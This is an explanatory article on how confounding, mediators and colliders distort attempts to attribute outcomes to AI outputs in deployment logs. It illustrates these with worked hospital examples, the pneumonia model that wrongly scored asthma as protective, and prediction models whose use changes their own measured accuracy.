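# Confounding when attributing observed outcomes to AI outputs in deployment data

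## What it means to say an AI output caused an outcome

Confounding, a long-standing problem in epidemiology and economics, distorts a comparison between two groups when they differ both in the cause under study and in something else that affects the result. The measured difference then combines both influences. Confounding matters for AI because many AI systems advise people and leave the decision to them. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) mentions officers who set bail after reading a computed risk score, doctors who use decision support, and managers who hire with the help of an automated assessment. Systems like these can leave records, called deployment data or logs, of what the system put out, what the person did and how the case turned out. Logs accumulate with little extra effort, and a natural use of them is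 to check whether cases went better when people took the advice.

That check can give the wrong answer, and can even make helpful advice look harmful or harmful advice look helpful. Advice is only one of many things that affect what happens to a patient or a defendant, and the cases in which people follow it are rarely a random sample of all cases. Estimating the effect of the advice itself requires some vocabulary, most of which statisticians settled decades ago for studying drugs and job-training programs.

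### From context to outcome

A case starts with a context, X, which is everything logged about the case before the AI system produces anything, such as a patient's age and test results or the text of a user's prompt. The system then shows an output, A, which may be a score, an alert, a recommendation or a written response. A person takes an action, D, which may or may not follow the output. The outcome, Y, is the later event or measurement that somebody wants to attribute to the output.

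The causal relationships can be drawn as a diagram with X, A, D and Y in a row and an arrow from each letter to the next. An arrow means that the first thing affects the second in at least one case. A missing arrow means that there is no direct effect in any case, which is a stronger claim. Another arrow runs from X straight to D, because doctors read the chart as well as the alert, and another from X to Y, because sicker patients do worse whatever anyone decides. U sits above the row and stands for whatever matters but is missing from the log: how ill the patient looks, how the defendant behaves in court, what the user actually wants. It has one arrow to D and one to Y. McLaughlin and Spiess draw nearly the same diagram for a human who decides with an algorithm's help, where U is the decision-maker's private information, which is unavailable to the algorithm.

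The diagram has no arrow directly from A to Y, which means the output can affect the outcome only through what the person does. That assumption is reasonable for a bail score that the defendant never hears about, but a chatbot's reply can calm or frighten the reader on its own, so a diagram of that case needs the arrow.

To say that following an AI's advice caused an outcome is to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Each case has two potential outcomes: Y(1), what would follow if the person acted on the advice, and Y(0), what would follow if the person did not. The effect in that case is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two outcomes occurs, so the difference cannot be observed. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and no amount of data removes it. Holland also insisted that a cause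 has an effect only relative to another cause. The claim that the advice helped is therefore incomplete until it specifies the alternative, such as no advice, the doctor's unaided judgment, or advice from last year's model.

An analyst cannot observe the same case both with and without the AI output, but can estimate the average effect over a stated group. This effect equals the difference between two averages, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], and the analyst can estimate each from different cases. The average can hide effects on individuals. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) describes an invented family of twenty in which ten members would die with a heart transplant and ten would die without one. The average effect is zero, yet the transplant would kill six members and save six others. Deployment data can therefore support a claim such as "following this advice lowers the rate of bad outcomes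 by five points among these patients", but seldom "this advice is why this patient died", which is what a complainant or a journalist usually wants to know.

D and Y can be associated in a log even when D has no effect on Y. One possible reason is a *confounder*, a variable that influences both which action or output a case gets and how the case turns out. U in the diagram is a confounder, and so is X until the analyst accounts for it. Hernán and Robins give the example that people who carry cigarette lighters get more lung cancer, because smokers carry lighters. Among non-smokers, the association disappears.

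A *mediator* lies on the route from cause to effect. Unlike a confounder, it should not be adjusted for when estimating the total effect, so adjusting for more variables is not always safer. In another of their examples, aspirin protects the heart by making platelets less sticky. If we compare people who take aspirin with people who do not, all at the same level of stickiness, aspirin looks useless because the comparison has removed the route by which it works.

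A *collider* is a common effect of two other things. It doesn't bias a comparison unless the analyst selects cases by it, because two unrelated causes of an event become related among the cases where the event occurred. The action D is a collider in the diagram, because the output and the unrecorded U both point into it. It is also the mediator between output and outcome. Suppose an analyst keeps only the cases in which a doctor ordered treatment, and compares those with an alert to those without. A doctor who orders treatment without an alert has probably noticed something worrying, while one who orders it with an alert may have noticed nothing except the alert. Patients treated under an alert will then tend to be healthier to begin with, and that alone will make the alert look protective, even if the hospital had assigned alerts at random.

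### Helpful advice that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 mild cases and 1,000 severe ones, and an AI system recommends the same precaution in all of them. The precaution cuts the rate of bad outcomes from 10% to 5% in mild cases and from 40% to 35% in severe ones, a benefit of five percentage points in both groups. Doctors follow the advice in only 20% of mild cases but in 80% of severe ones, because they see more reason to act when the patient is very ill. Within each severity level, patients whose doctors follow the advice are otherwise no different from the rest.

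| | Advice followed | Advice not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10 bad outcomes in 200 (5%) | 80 in 800 (10%) |
| Severe | 280 in 800 (35%) | 80 in 200 (40%) |
| All cases | 290 in 1,000 (29%) | 160 in 1,000 (16%) |

Every row except the bottom one shows the advice helping. The bottom row makes the advice seem to nearly double the rate of bad outcomes because it mostly compares severe patients with mild ones. Four fifths of the cases where the advice was followed are severe, and four fifths of the others are mild.

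We can correct for severity by comparing outcomes within each severity level and then averaging the results, weighting each level by its share of all 2,000 cases. If every doctor followed the advice, the rate would be half of 5% plus half of 35%, which is 20%. If none did, it would be half of 10% plus half of 40%, which is 25%. The true benefit of the advice is therefore five percentage points.

The distortion was exactly 18 percentage points. If the doctors in the followed cases had ignored the advice, 10% of their 200 mild patients and 40% of their 800 severe ones would have done badly, which is 340 in all, or 34%. The other group's rate was 16%. Following the advice reduced that 18-point difference by five points, leaving the 13-point gap seen in the log.

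All of this depends on the log recording severity. Without it, the only figures available would be 29% and 16%. Those figures are equally consistent with advice that helps by five points but is followed more often in severe cases, and with advice that does 13 points of harm to patients who were otherwise alike. Logging another million cases with the same columns would not show which explanation is right.

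The same pattern occurs in real prediction models. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of heart disease and stroke built from the primary-care records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. If the medication input alone is changed, so that she does not take it, the predicted risk falls to 8%. This difference is not a reason for her to stop taking the medication. It likely arises because earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, both led doctors to prescribe the medication and raised patients' risk. Similarly, a pneumonia model once rated asthma patients as low-risk because hospitals had treated them so intensively.

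The invented hospital also illustrates selecting on a collider. Suppose it adds a case to a review file whenever a doctor rejects the advice or the patient does badly. The file then contains all 1,000 rejected cases, 160 of them with bad outcomes, but only the 290 followed cases that had bad outcomes. Inside the file, 100% of the patients whose doctors followed the advice did badly, against 16% of the rest. Comparing patients of the same severity does not fix this, because the file leaves out the followed cases that went well. Complaints and voluntary ratings can have the same defect if both the output and the outcome affect who submits one.

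### When a comparison gives an effect

The calculation that rescued the invented advice has a general form, which Hernán and Robins call standardization:

E[Y(1)] = Σₓ E[Y | D = 1, X = x] · Pr(X = x)

The left side is the average outcome if every case had followed the advice, which nobody has observed. The right side can be computed from the log by taking the average outcome among followed cases of each kind x and weighting it by how common that kind is. The same formula with D = 0 gives the average outcome if no case had followed the advice, which is also needed to calculate the effect. Weighting each case by the inverse of its propensity, the probability that such a case received the action it did, gives the same result. The equality depends on four conditions.

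*Consistency* requires that the action recorded in the log be the same one the causal question asks about. If "followed" covers both doctors who acted at once and doctors who acted two days later, Y(1) has no single value. Hernán and Robins imagine two randomized trials of an operation, with identical protocols and populations, that reach different results because one sent the riskiest patients to the most experienced surgeons and the other did not. Deployment data is prone to the same vagueness. If a vendor updates the model but the log keeps the same product name, "the output" refers to the outputs of two different models. Complete precision is impossible, and Hernán and Robins ask only that the action be specified well enough that experts see no meaningful vagueness left.

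*No unrecorded confounding* means that, among cases with the same recorded context, those where people followed the advice and those where they did not would have fared equally well under the same action. This holds in the invented hospital by construction. In a real hospital nobody can check it, because that would require knowing what would have happened under the actions not taken. Recording more context makes the condition more believable but cannot prove it. The assumption is especially doubtful for decisions to override an AI system, since a common reason for keeping a human in the loop is that the human may notice things the system has no record of.

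*Overlap* requires that every kind of case had some chance of receiving each action or output being compared. If hospital policy had forced doctors to follow the advice in all severe cases, the log would contain no severe cases in which they didn't, and so no data on how those patients fare without it. Analysts can at least detect this failure by counting the cases in each group. It is common when outputs follow a fixed rule. For example, an alert that fires above a set score reaches every case above that score and none below it.

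Language models are different because they usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt could have produced another response. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) uses this randomness by proposing that systems log the content a user saw, an alternative the system could have shown, and the relative probability of the two. Analysts can use these pairs to estimate certain average effects, even when unrecorded traits of users shape both what they like and which alternatives the system would have generated for them. For example, they can estimate the effect of more formal responses as that system writes them, which includes the effects of any other features that tend to accompany formality in its writing. Estimating the effect of formality alone requires further assumptions.

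The last condition is *no spillover*, which means that the output or action in one case must not change the outcome in another. The condition fails when a doctor learns from Monday's alerts what to look for and treats Tuesday's patients differently, with or without an alert. It also fails when a triage tool moves one patient up the queue and another down as a result. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that faced this problem. A judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, received a computed risk assessment in a random subset of bail hearings. The researchers analyzed only first arrests, to make it more credible that the judge's decision in one case did not depend on whether earlier cases had included an assessment. Random assignment secures overlap and removes confounding of whatever the experimenter assigns, but it does not prevent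 spillover.

### Showing, following and replacing

People put three different questions to the same log, and often take the answer to one for the answer to another.

The effect of *showing* an output, usually called the intention-to-treat effect, is the difference between outcomes when the output is shown, whether or not people follow it, and outcomes when it is hidden. In the invented hospital, suppose no doctor would take the precaution unprompted. With the advice on every screen, 450 of the 2,000 patients (22.5%) do badly, compared with 25% if the advice were hidden. Showing it therefore reduces bad outcomes by 2.5 percentage points, half the benefit of following it, because doctors follow it half the time. An administrator deciding whether to pay for the system needs this smaller number.

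The five-point figure is the effect of following the output, which is the effect that concerns a doctor with a patient in front of them. It is harder to estimate from a log, because the doctor chooses whether to follow the output, for reasons the log may not contain. A decision that matches an output also wasn't necessarily caused by it. In the Dane County trial, the judge's decision matched the system's recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where the judge received it. Ben-Michael and colleagues also computed what the system would have recommended in the cases where the judge did not receive it, and the decision matched in 69.9% of those. Providing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 points and left the judge's misclassification rate unchanged. A log of only the hearings where the judge received the recommendation would show the 75.5% agreement, but not that most of it would have occurred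 anyway.

Because the study randomized who received the recommendation, Ben-Michael and colleagues also did not have to assume anything about why the judge ruled one way or the other. An analyst who compares cases where the judge followed the advice with cases where the judge didn't has to assume a lot about those reasons.

Developers often ask how outcomes would change if one system replaced another. When users pick the model themselves, their choice is another source of confounding. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, chooses a model with a reputation for it, and rates its summaries highly. The ratings then reflect who chose the model as well as how it writes. Jin and Syrgkanis define a model's value as the average outcome if the whole target population used it, and show how to recover that value from two sources.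 Rerunning each model on stored prompts gives the outputs it would have produced, and a small experiment that assigns models at random gives a fair way to score those outputs. The large log of voluntary choices can reduce noise in the estimate but does not help make the comparison valid. They also assume that a user's unrecorded traits affect the output only through the stored prompt and the choice of model. This assumption suits single replies but fails in long conversations, where each message from the user depends on their reaction to the previous reply.

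Replacement also changes how people react, which a ranking by accuracy doesn't measure. McLaughlin and Spiess split the value of a recommendation system into the outcome if people followed every recommendation and the gain or loss from the cases where they depart from it. In their online experiment, each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The best results came from an algorithm designed on the assumption that people would follow it mainly when they were unsure. Participants who had its help did better than unassisted participants, the best algorithm working alone, and participants whose algorithm was aimed directly at the right hiring decision. A developer who compared the systems by their stand-alone performance would have picked the one that helped people less.

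### Outcomes as a training signal

When developers feed outcomes back into a language model, confounding can distort the model's training as well as the measurement of its effects. In a common form of training, the model writes responses, something scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The scores usually come from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict how good a response is, most often from records of which of two responses a person preferred. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the standard formula: the probability that response y beats response y′ on prompt x is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where r is the reward and σ turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding the same amount to both leaves the probability unchanged, even if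 that amount varies from prompt to prompt.

A raw outcome does not include that subtraction. Training can change the response but not how ill the user was, so the score has to reflect what the response added. Suppose that in the invented table, "advice followed" stands for response B and "advice not followed" for response A, with B going mostly to severe cases. B succeeds 71% of the time and A 84%, so training on raw outcomes favours A. But if everyone received A, 25% of users would have a bad outcome, compared with 20% if everyone received B. A reward model may learn to adjust for severity when the prompt includes it, but many users will not have mentioned it.

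## The pneumonia model that scored asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients were at low enough risk to recover at home and which to admit. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods of predicting which patients would die, using data recorded at hospital admission.

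The records covered 14,199 adult inpatients at 78 American hospitals. A model trained on these records estimates the risk of dying in hospital, but the doctor needs to know the risk of dying at home. Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient who is very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would test this assumption directly, but the researchers ruled that out as unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home.

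One of the eight methods produced if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give the example of a rule that predicts low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level. Their clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of the patients labelled low-risk to die. One set of rules met that target on 4,352 test patients. It labelled 1,521 of them low-risk and 15 of those died, but all 1,521 had received hospital care.

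*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015, by Caruana, who had worked on the original project, Lou and colleagues) reports that the rule learner also found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The paper's explanation is that hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. A model that recommended home care because of this rule would deprive asthmatics of the treatment that lowered their death rate.

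The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, whose hundreds or thousands of numerical weights are very hard to interpret. The team assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew how to correct for asthma, but not what else might need correcting. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive care, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The team therefore chose logistic regression, which gives each feature a visible weight. It also scored asthma as protective, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

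Choosing logistic regression over the neural network may have sacrificed less accuracy than the usual figures suggest. Caruana and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the bad outcome than to one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The figures match those in Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, which used a different set of 2,287 patients and counted severe complications as well as deaths. In that study, logistic regression scored 0.83 when trained on 1,200 patients but 0.77 when trained on 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers selected variables. On the original 14,199 patients, the neural network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

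### The same pattern in 2015

Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 records with a kind of model that is both flexible and readable. It adds up a separate score for each feature, plus scores for a few pairs of features:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that a doctor can inspect on a graph, and a score above zero means the feature raises the predicted risk. The records had 46 features per patient, and 10.86% of the patients had died. The model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It was also no less accurate than random forests, a popular method that is hard to interpret, which reached 0.846.

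Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Using the same records, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) later found in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* that the odds of death were 20% lower with asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower with chest pain. These findings did not depend on the type of model.

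Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients with lung disease or chest pain had also received earlier or more aggressive care. There is some reason to doubt this for chest pain. Cooper and colleagues (1997) list what appears to be the same variable as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. Doctors may not have seen this symptom of the current illness as a warning sign the way they would a history of heart trouble.

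### An accurate prediction that gives dangerous advice

A model can predict deaths correctly and still recommend the wrong care. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2,000 asthmatics come to hospital with pneumonia. Of these, 1,900 go to intensive care, and 95 (5%) die. The other 100 do not get intensive care, and 25 die. In total, 120 of the 2,000 die, or 6%, compared with 11% of patients without asthma. Suppose also that any asthmatic would face a 25% risk of death without intensive care. If a model sends all 2,000 home because 6% is less than 11%, about 500 would die instead of 120.

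The 6% is a correct prediction of what happens to asthmatics under the hospitals' existing practice. Intensive care is a mediator between asthma and death, so the death rate among asthmatics already includes the benefit of that care. The decision to send someone home depends on a prediction under intervention, which is the risk if the hospital withholds intensive care.

More data of the same kind would only make the 6% death rate for asthmatics more precise. In the 1997 study, the neural network's errors barely fell after about 3,000 training cases. A more accurate algorithm would not help either, because it would reproduce the 6% more closely. The error rates of all eight methods in the study were within one percentage point of each other. The usual check on held-out patients would not reveal the problem, because those patients received the same care. A model that gave asthmatics a 25% risk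 would look worse on that check, because only 6% of them died.

A record of who received intensive care could help. The analyst could then see the 25% rate among the 100 asthmatics who went without it, although this is a fair estimate for the other 1,900 only if the two groups were otherwise alike. If every asthmatic had received intensive care, there would be no asthmatics without it to use as a comparison. Caruana gave a similar example in an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, of a hospital that gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain heart conditions.

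### Repairing the model by hand

Caruana and colleagues discuss several ways to fix the asthma problem. The simplest is to delete the asthma term, so an asthmatic gets the same score as a similar patient without asthma. In the invented example, this raises the predicted risk from 6% to about 11%, still less than half the true 25%. Training a new model on data without asthmatics has much the same result, because the model then scores them like everyone else. Removing the asthma feature and retraining on all patients may achieve even less, because related features such as wheezing can still lower asthmatics' predicted risk.

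An expert can also redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk. This could produce the right answer, but only if the expert knows how far to move the asthma score. In the invented example, it has to go from −0.66 to +0.99 on the log-odds scale. The original records have no information about treatment, so the expert would have to get the +0.99 from another source.

The crudest fix is to relabel every asthmatic in the training data as having died. The model will then predict almost certain death for asthmatics, and doctors who follow it will admit them all. That is safe for the admission decision, but the output is no longer a probability of death. The model may also overestimate the risk from wheezing and other features common among asthmatics.

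All of these repairs depend on a doctor's belief that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, which could not have come from the model. Other odd patterns are harder to judge. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes how a physician and other researchers removed the effect of asthma from the same pneumonia model. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients over 100 than for slightly younger ones. Physicians wanted to fix this too, because they feared it would deprive very old people of care. Caruana and colleagues had thought the drop was probably noise, since the data included so few people of that age, but also mentioned that people who live that long may be unusually robust. Effective treatment can also produce a drop like this.

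A readable model also helps only if somebody notices that a pattern is odd. Suppose intensive care had been less effective, and 14% of the asthmatics had died instead of 6%. The graph would then show asthma raising the risk above the 11% of other patients, as any doctor would expect, and probably nobody would object. Yet the model's estimate would still be far below the 25% risk asthmatics would face without intensive care. According to Caruana and colleagues, the 1990s team missed a similar problem with chest pain and chronic lung disease, even though some of their models were readable.

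### What the records show about the patients' care

The evidence that intensive care explains the asthma pattern is weaker than the story's fame suggests. Caruana and colleagues state the explanation as fact but give no figures. Ambrosino and colleagues do not print the asthma rule. The 1997 study reports no finding about asthma, and none of its 46 features records treatment or intensive care, so nobody can test the explanation with those features alone. Cooper and colleagues (2005) had data on intensive care but did not report it separately for patients with asthma.

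Later accounts are more cautious or explain the pattern differently. *Interpretability, Then What?* says earlier and more intensive care could explain it, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) calls better care a possible reason. The introduction to the North Carolina Medical Journal interview attributes the pattern to asthmatics seeking help as soon as they noticed symptoms and then receiving high-quality care, and does not mention intensive care.

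Selection might also contribute, because the 14,199 records include only people whom doctors admitted. If doctors admitted asthmatics with fairly mild pneumonia as a precaution, the asthmatics in the data would have been less ill on admission than other inpatients. The 46 features would capture some of this difference but perhaps not all.

Some evidence also suggests that asthmatics can do better than other patients even when everyone is in intensive care. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* followed 2,469 patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. This shows that such a gap can arise without a difference in intensive-care admission, but the figures are unadjusted and concern a different illness, so they do not refute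 the intensive-care explanation for pneumonia.

If intensive care saved the asthmatics, sending them home would be very dangerous, but if doctors had admitted many mild cases, a good number of the asthmatics would have been fine at home. The published data fit both explanations. Caution was still sensible because a mistake could have killed people, but the claim that these asthmatics had a much higher risk without hospital care rests on medical judgment rather than measurement.

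Cooper and colleagues proposed in 1997 to test such a tool by giving it to randomly selected doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Their 2005 paper cites a controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients in which doctors had access to a model's mortality predictions. The trial found less use of hospital resources and no harm to patients' well-being. These findings are encouraging, but an overall result can hide harm to a small group such as asthmatics.

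### Jumps in risk at round numbers

Lengerich and colleagues use the same kind of distortion to look for places where treatment changes outcomes. Doctors often start a treatment when a test result crosses a round number, but a patient's underlying risk should change smoothly as the result gets worse. A sudden jump in the death rate at a round number therefore suggests that care changes there. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the death rate can instead rise as the result worsens and then fall among the sickest patients, who get the most treatment.

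To find jumps automatically, Lengerich and colleagues fit a readable model much like the one from 2015. At each possible threshold, they compare how well the fitted curve explains the deaths with how well it explains them when a straight line replaces the jump. To find humps, they look for places where the curve stops rising and starts to fall. They ignore dips, because a dip is expected when the healthy range is in the middle of a scale.

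In the pneumonia records, risk jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with creatinine above 5 mg/dL, a sign of advanced kidney failure, than for some patients with healthier kidneys. To see whether treatment could explain patterns like these, Lengerich and colleagues used intensive-care records from a Boston hospital that include treatments. In the most recent of these, covering 76,540 hospital stays, the risk of death was highest at creatinine levels of 3 to 5 and fell at higher levels. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6. The risk from high blood sodium began to fall at 150 mEq/L, a level at which doctors gave more water and electrolytes.

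This is more direct evidence than anyone has published for asthma, because it shows that care changes at around the same levels as risk does. It still does not prove that the treatments caused the drop. Doctors may change several things at once, and patients with extremely high creatinine may differ in other ways, for example because many have lived with kidney disease for years. Lengerich and colleagues say prospective studies are needed to establish causation. Regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, can give stronger evidence under additional conditions.

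The search for jumps and humps also works only for measurements on a scale. Asthma is recorded as yes or no, so it has no curve that could show a jump. Finding the original problem would still require someone to look at the asthma score and recognize that it has the wrong sign.

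## Choosing between predicting an outcome and estimating the effect of acting

The pneumonia models estimated how asthmatics fare with hospital care, but doctors needed to know how they would fare at home. Similar mismatches can occur wherever people use predictions to decide what to do. An analyst with a log can aim at any of three quantities, each an average over cases with the same recorded context X:

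- E[Y | X] is the risk under current practice, which includes the results of whatever people usually do about such cases.
- E[Y(d) | X] is the risk if all such cases received action d. An estimate of this is a *prediction under intervention*.
- E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] is the effect of acting. If Y is a bad outcome, acting helps when this number is negative.

Predicted outcomes and estimated effects of acting can rank the same people differently. Suppose a hospital sees three kinds of patients who could receive a treatment, and doctors choose at random whom to treat within each kind.

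| Patients | Treated now | Risk under current practice | Risk if untreated | Risk if treated | Benefit of treating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind A | 50% | 29% | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
| Kind B | 90% | 11.5% | 25% | 10% | 15 points |
| Kind C | 0% | 12% | 12% | 6% | 6 points |

The risk under current practice is the average of the treated and untreated risks, weighted by the share of patients doctors treat. For kind B, that is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 25% = 11.5%. If the hospital can treat only one kind and chooses by either of the first two risk columns, it will choose A, although B would benefit more than seven times as much. Judged by their risk under current practice, B patients even look like the safest to stop treating.

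### Decisions that need only a prediction

Some decisions don't require a causal estimate. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella with a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought. The umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so a forecast is enough. The rain dance is worth paying for only if it causes rain. If π is the payoff from action D when the outcome is Y, then

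dπ/dD = ∂π/∂D + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂D)

The first term is the direct value of the action, which can depend on Y, so estimating it can require predicting Y. The second is the action's effect on Y multiplied by the value of a change in Y. When the action is carrying an umbrella, the second term is zero because the umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains. A rain dance has no direct value, so the first term is zero and any benefit would have to come from causing rain.

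Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement among Americans on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little for someone who dies within a year. They trained a model on 65,395 operations, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on another 32,695. Of all patients, 4.2% died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, the figure was 43.5% according to the paper's table and 56% according to its text. The analysis left out deaths in the first month because the operation may have caused some of them.

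Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that giving the riskiest 10% of operations to other eligible patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. Reallocating operations also requires predictions for the patients who would receive them instead, but the model was trained only on people who had the operation. Surgeons may have turned down some of the other eligible patients because of frailty that insurance claims do not record. If so, the model would underestimate how many of those patients would die.

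Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment drop-in*, mention palliative care as another setting where prediction can suffice, because families may want to know what to expect even if nobody is trying to change it. Other decisions need a prediction under intervention but not an estimate of the treatment's effect. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that a patient whose risk without treatment is low may not need treatment, however well it works. The effect matters when treatment is scarce, expensive or unpleasant, because someone must judge whether the improvement is worth it.

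### Three ways to mishandle past treatment

Developers usually train a model on records in which some people already received the treatment the model is meant to guide. Van Geloven and colleagues call the resulting mistakes *causal blind spots* and find them in three common approaches.

The simplest approach is to ignore the treatment, which gives the risk under current practice. QRISK3, a model that British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, predicts the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. Its developers did not account for people in the data who started statins during those ten years. A patient may therefore have a low score because similar patients later took the drug, and the score doesn't show what would happen without it. An AI system's own alerts can cause the same problem. If nurses have been acting on an alert for two years, the risk in the latest records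 has already been lowered by any benefit of their response.

Sperrin and colleagues discuss a correction that builds the effect of statins, as measured in randomized trials, into the model. This avoids estimating the effect from confounded records, but it assumes that the trial result applies to the model's patients. The correction is also hard to test, because nobody observes how patients who took statins would have done without them. The researchers who proposed it estimated those missing outcomes using the same trial result, so their test could not show whether that result was wrong for these patients.

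A second approach is to include treatment as a predictor and let the user switch it on and off. Confounding can make the results misleading, as in the New Zealand model, where blood-pressure medication appeared to raise the risk of heart disease. Selection can also mislead, as in several models of people with heart conditions, where obesity was associated with lower death rates. One possible reason is that obesity had caused many of the obese patients' heart problems, while thinner patients more often had other, more dangerous causes that gaining weight would not remove.

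Including a mediator in a model can also hide part of the effect. A study of over 17 million British adults suggested that smokers had a lower risk of dying from COVID-19, partly because the model included respiratory diseases that smoking causes. The study warned against a causal reading, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, France nearly excluded smokers from its policies to shield vulnerable people. Sperrin and colleagues have heard of users entering a lower weight into a heart-risk calculator to see what dieting would achieve, and suspect the practice is widespread.

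The third approach is to use data only from untreated people and call the result the risk without treatment, but this does not remove the confounding. Van Geloven and colleagues expect that training the New Zealand model only on people not taking the medication would give about the same misleadingly low risk as switching off the model's medication input, because those people were already healthier.

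Excluding everyone who starts treatment later adds another error, called *immortal time bias*. People who die before they can start treatment stay in the data, while some who live longer start treatment and are excluded. This makes the untreated group look sicker than it was.

Including only treated people in the data causes a similar problem. A review of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to blood outside the body, found 58 studies that used only patients who had received ECMO. Eleven of those studies explicitly aimed to help doctors decide which new patients should get it.

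A prediction under intervention has to account for how people came to be treated. If Z stands for recorded confounders that are not among the model's predictors, the calculation is

E[Y(d) | X = x] = Σ_z E[Y | D = d, X = x, Z = z] · Pr(Z = z | X = x)

This applies the standardization formula from the hypothetical hospital example separately to each kind of patient. The analyst needs Z to build the model, but the doctor can use the model without it. The result is valid only under the conditions given earlier, including that no unrecorded confounding remains after accounting for X and Z.

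### Predictions that change their own accuracy

When people act on a model's predictions, they change the outcomes used to judge them. If a model warns of a heart attack, a doctor may prescribe a drug that prevents it, and the warning then looks like a false alarm in the log. A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses coma patients who die because doctors predicted a poor outcome and withdrew life support. The prediction looks correct even if the patient would have recovered.

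Hospitals often judge a model by its AUC. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) proves that a model can keep or even improve its AUC while its use harms patients. In the paper's example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model to predict survival and keeps treating only the patients predicted to live longer, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

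Van Amsterdam and colleagues give no figures for this example, so suppose there are 1,000 patients with each type of tumour. With radiotherapy, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive six months. Without it, survival stays at 60% in the slow group but falls to 20% in the fast group. With only two groups, AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors who had slow tumours and the share of deaths that were among patients with fast ones. With radiotherapy, both shares are 600 in 1,000, so the AUC is 0.60. Without it, 200 more patients die, which raises the shares to 600 in 800 and 800 in 1,200, and the AUC to 0.71.

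The reverse can happen with a successful warning. Suppose that, without treatment, 40% of 1,000 high-risk patients and 10% of 1,000 low-risk patients have heart attacks. A model identifies the high-risk patients, doctors give them a preventive drug, and their heart attack rate falls to 20%. The drug has prevented 200 heart attacks, but the model's AUC has dropped from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it.

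A change in AUC can still be informative if the hospital's previous practice is known. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a treatment never does harm and a model directs it to patients with a good outlook, AUC cannot fall. An increase means that patients no longer treated did worse if the hospital used to treat everyone, or that newly treated patients did better if it used to treat no one. The proof covers only models with a single yes-or-no feature and hospitals that previously treated everyone or no one. In practice, doctors usually treat some patients in each group, so AUC alone is a poor guide.

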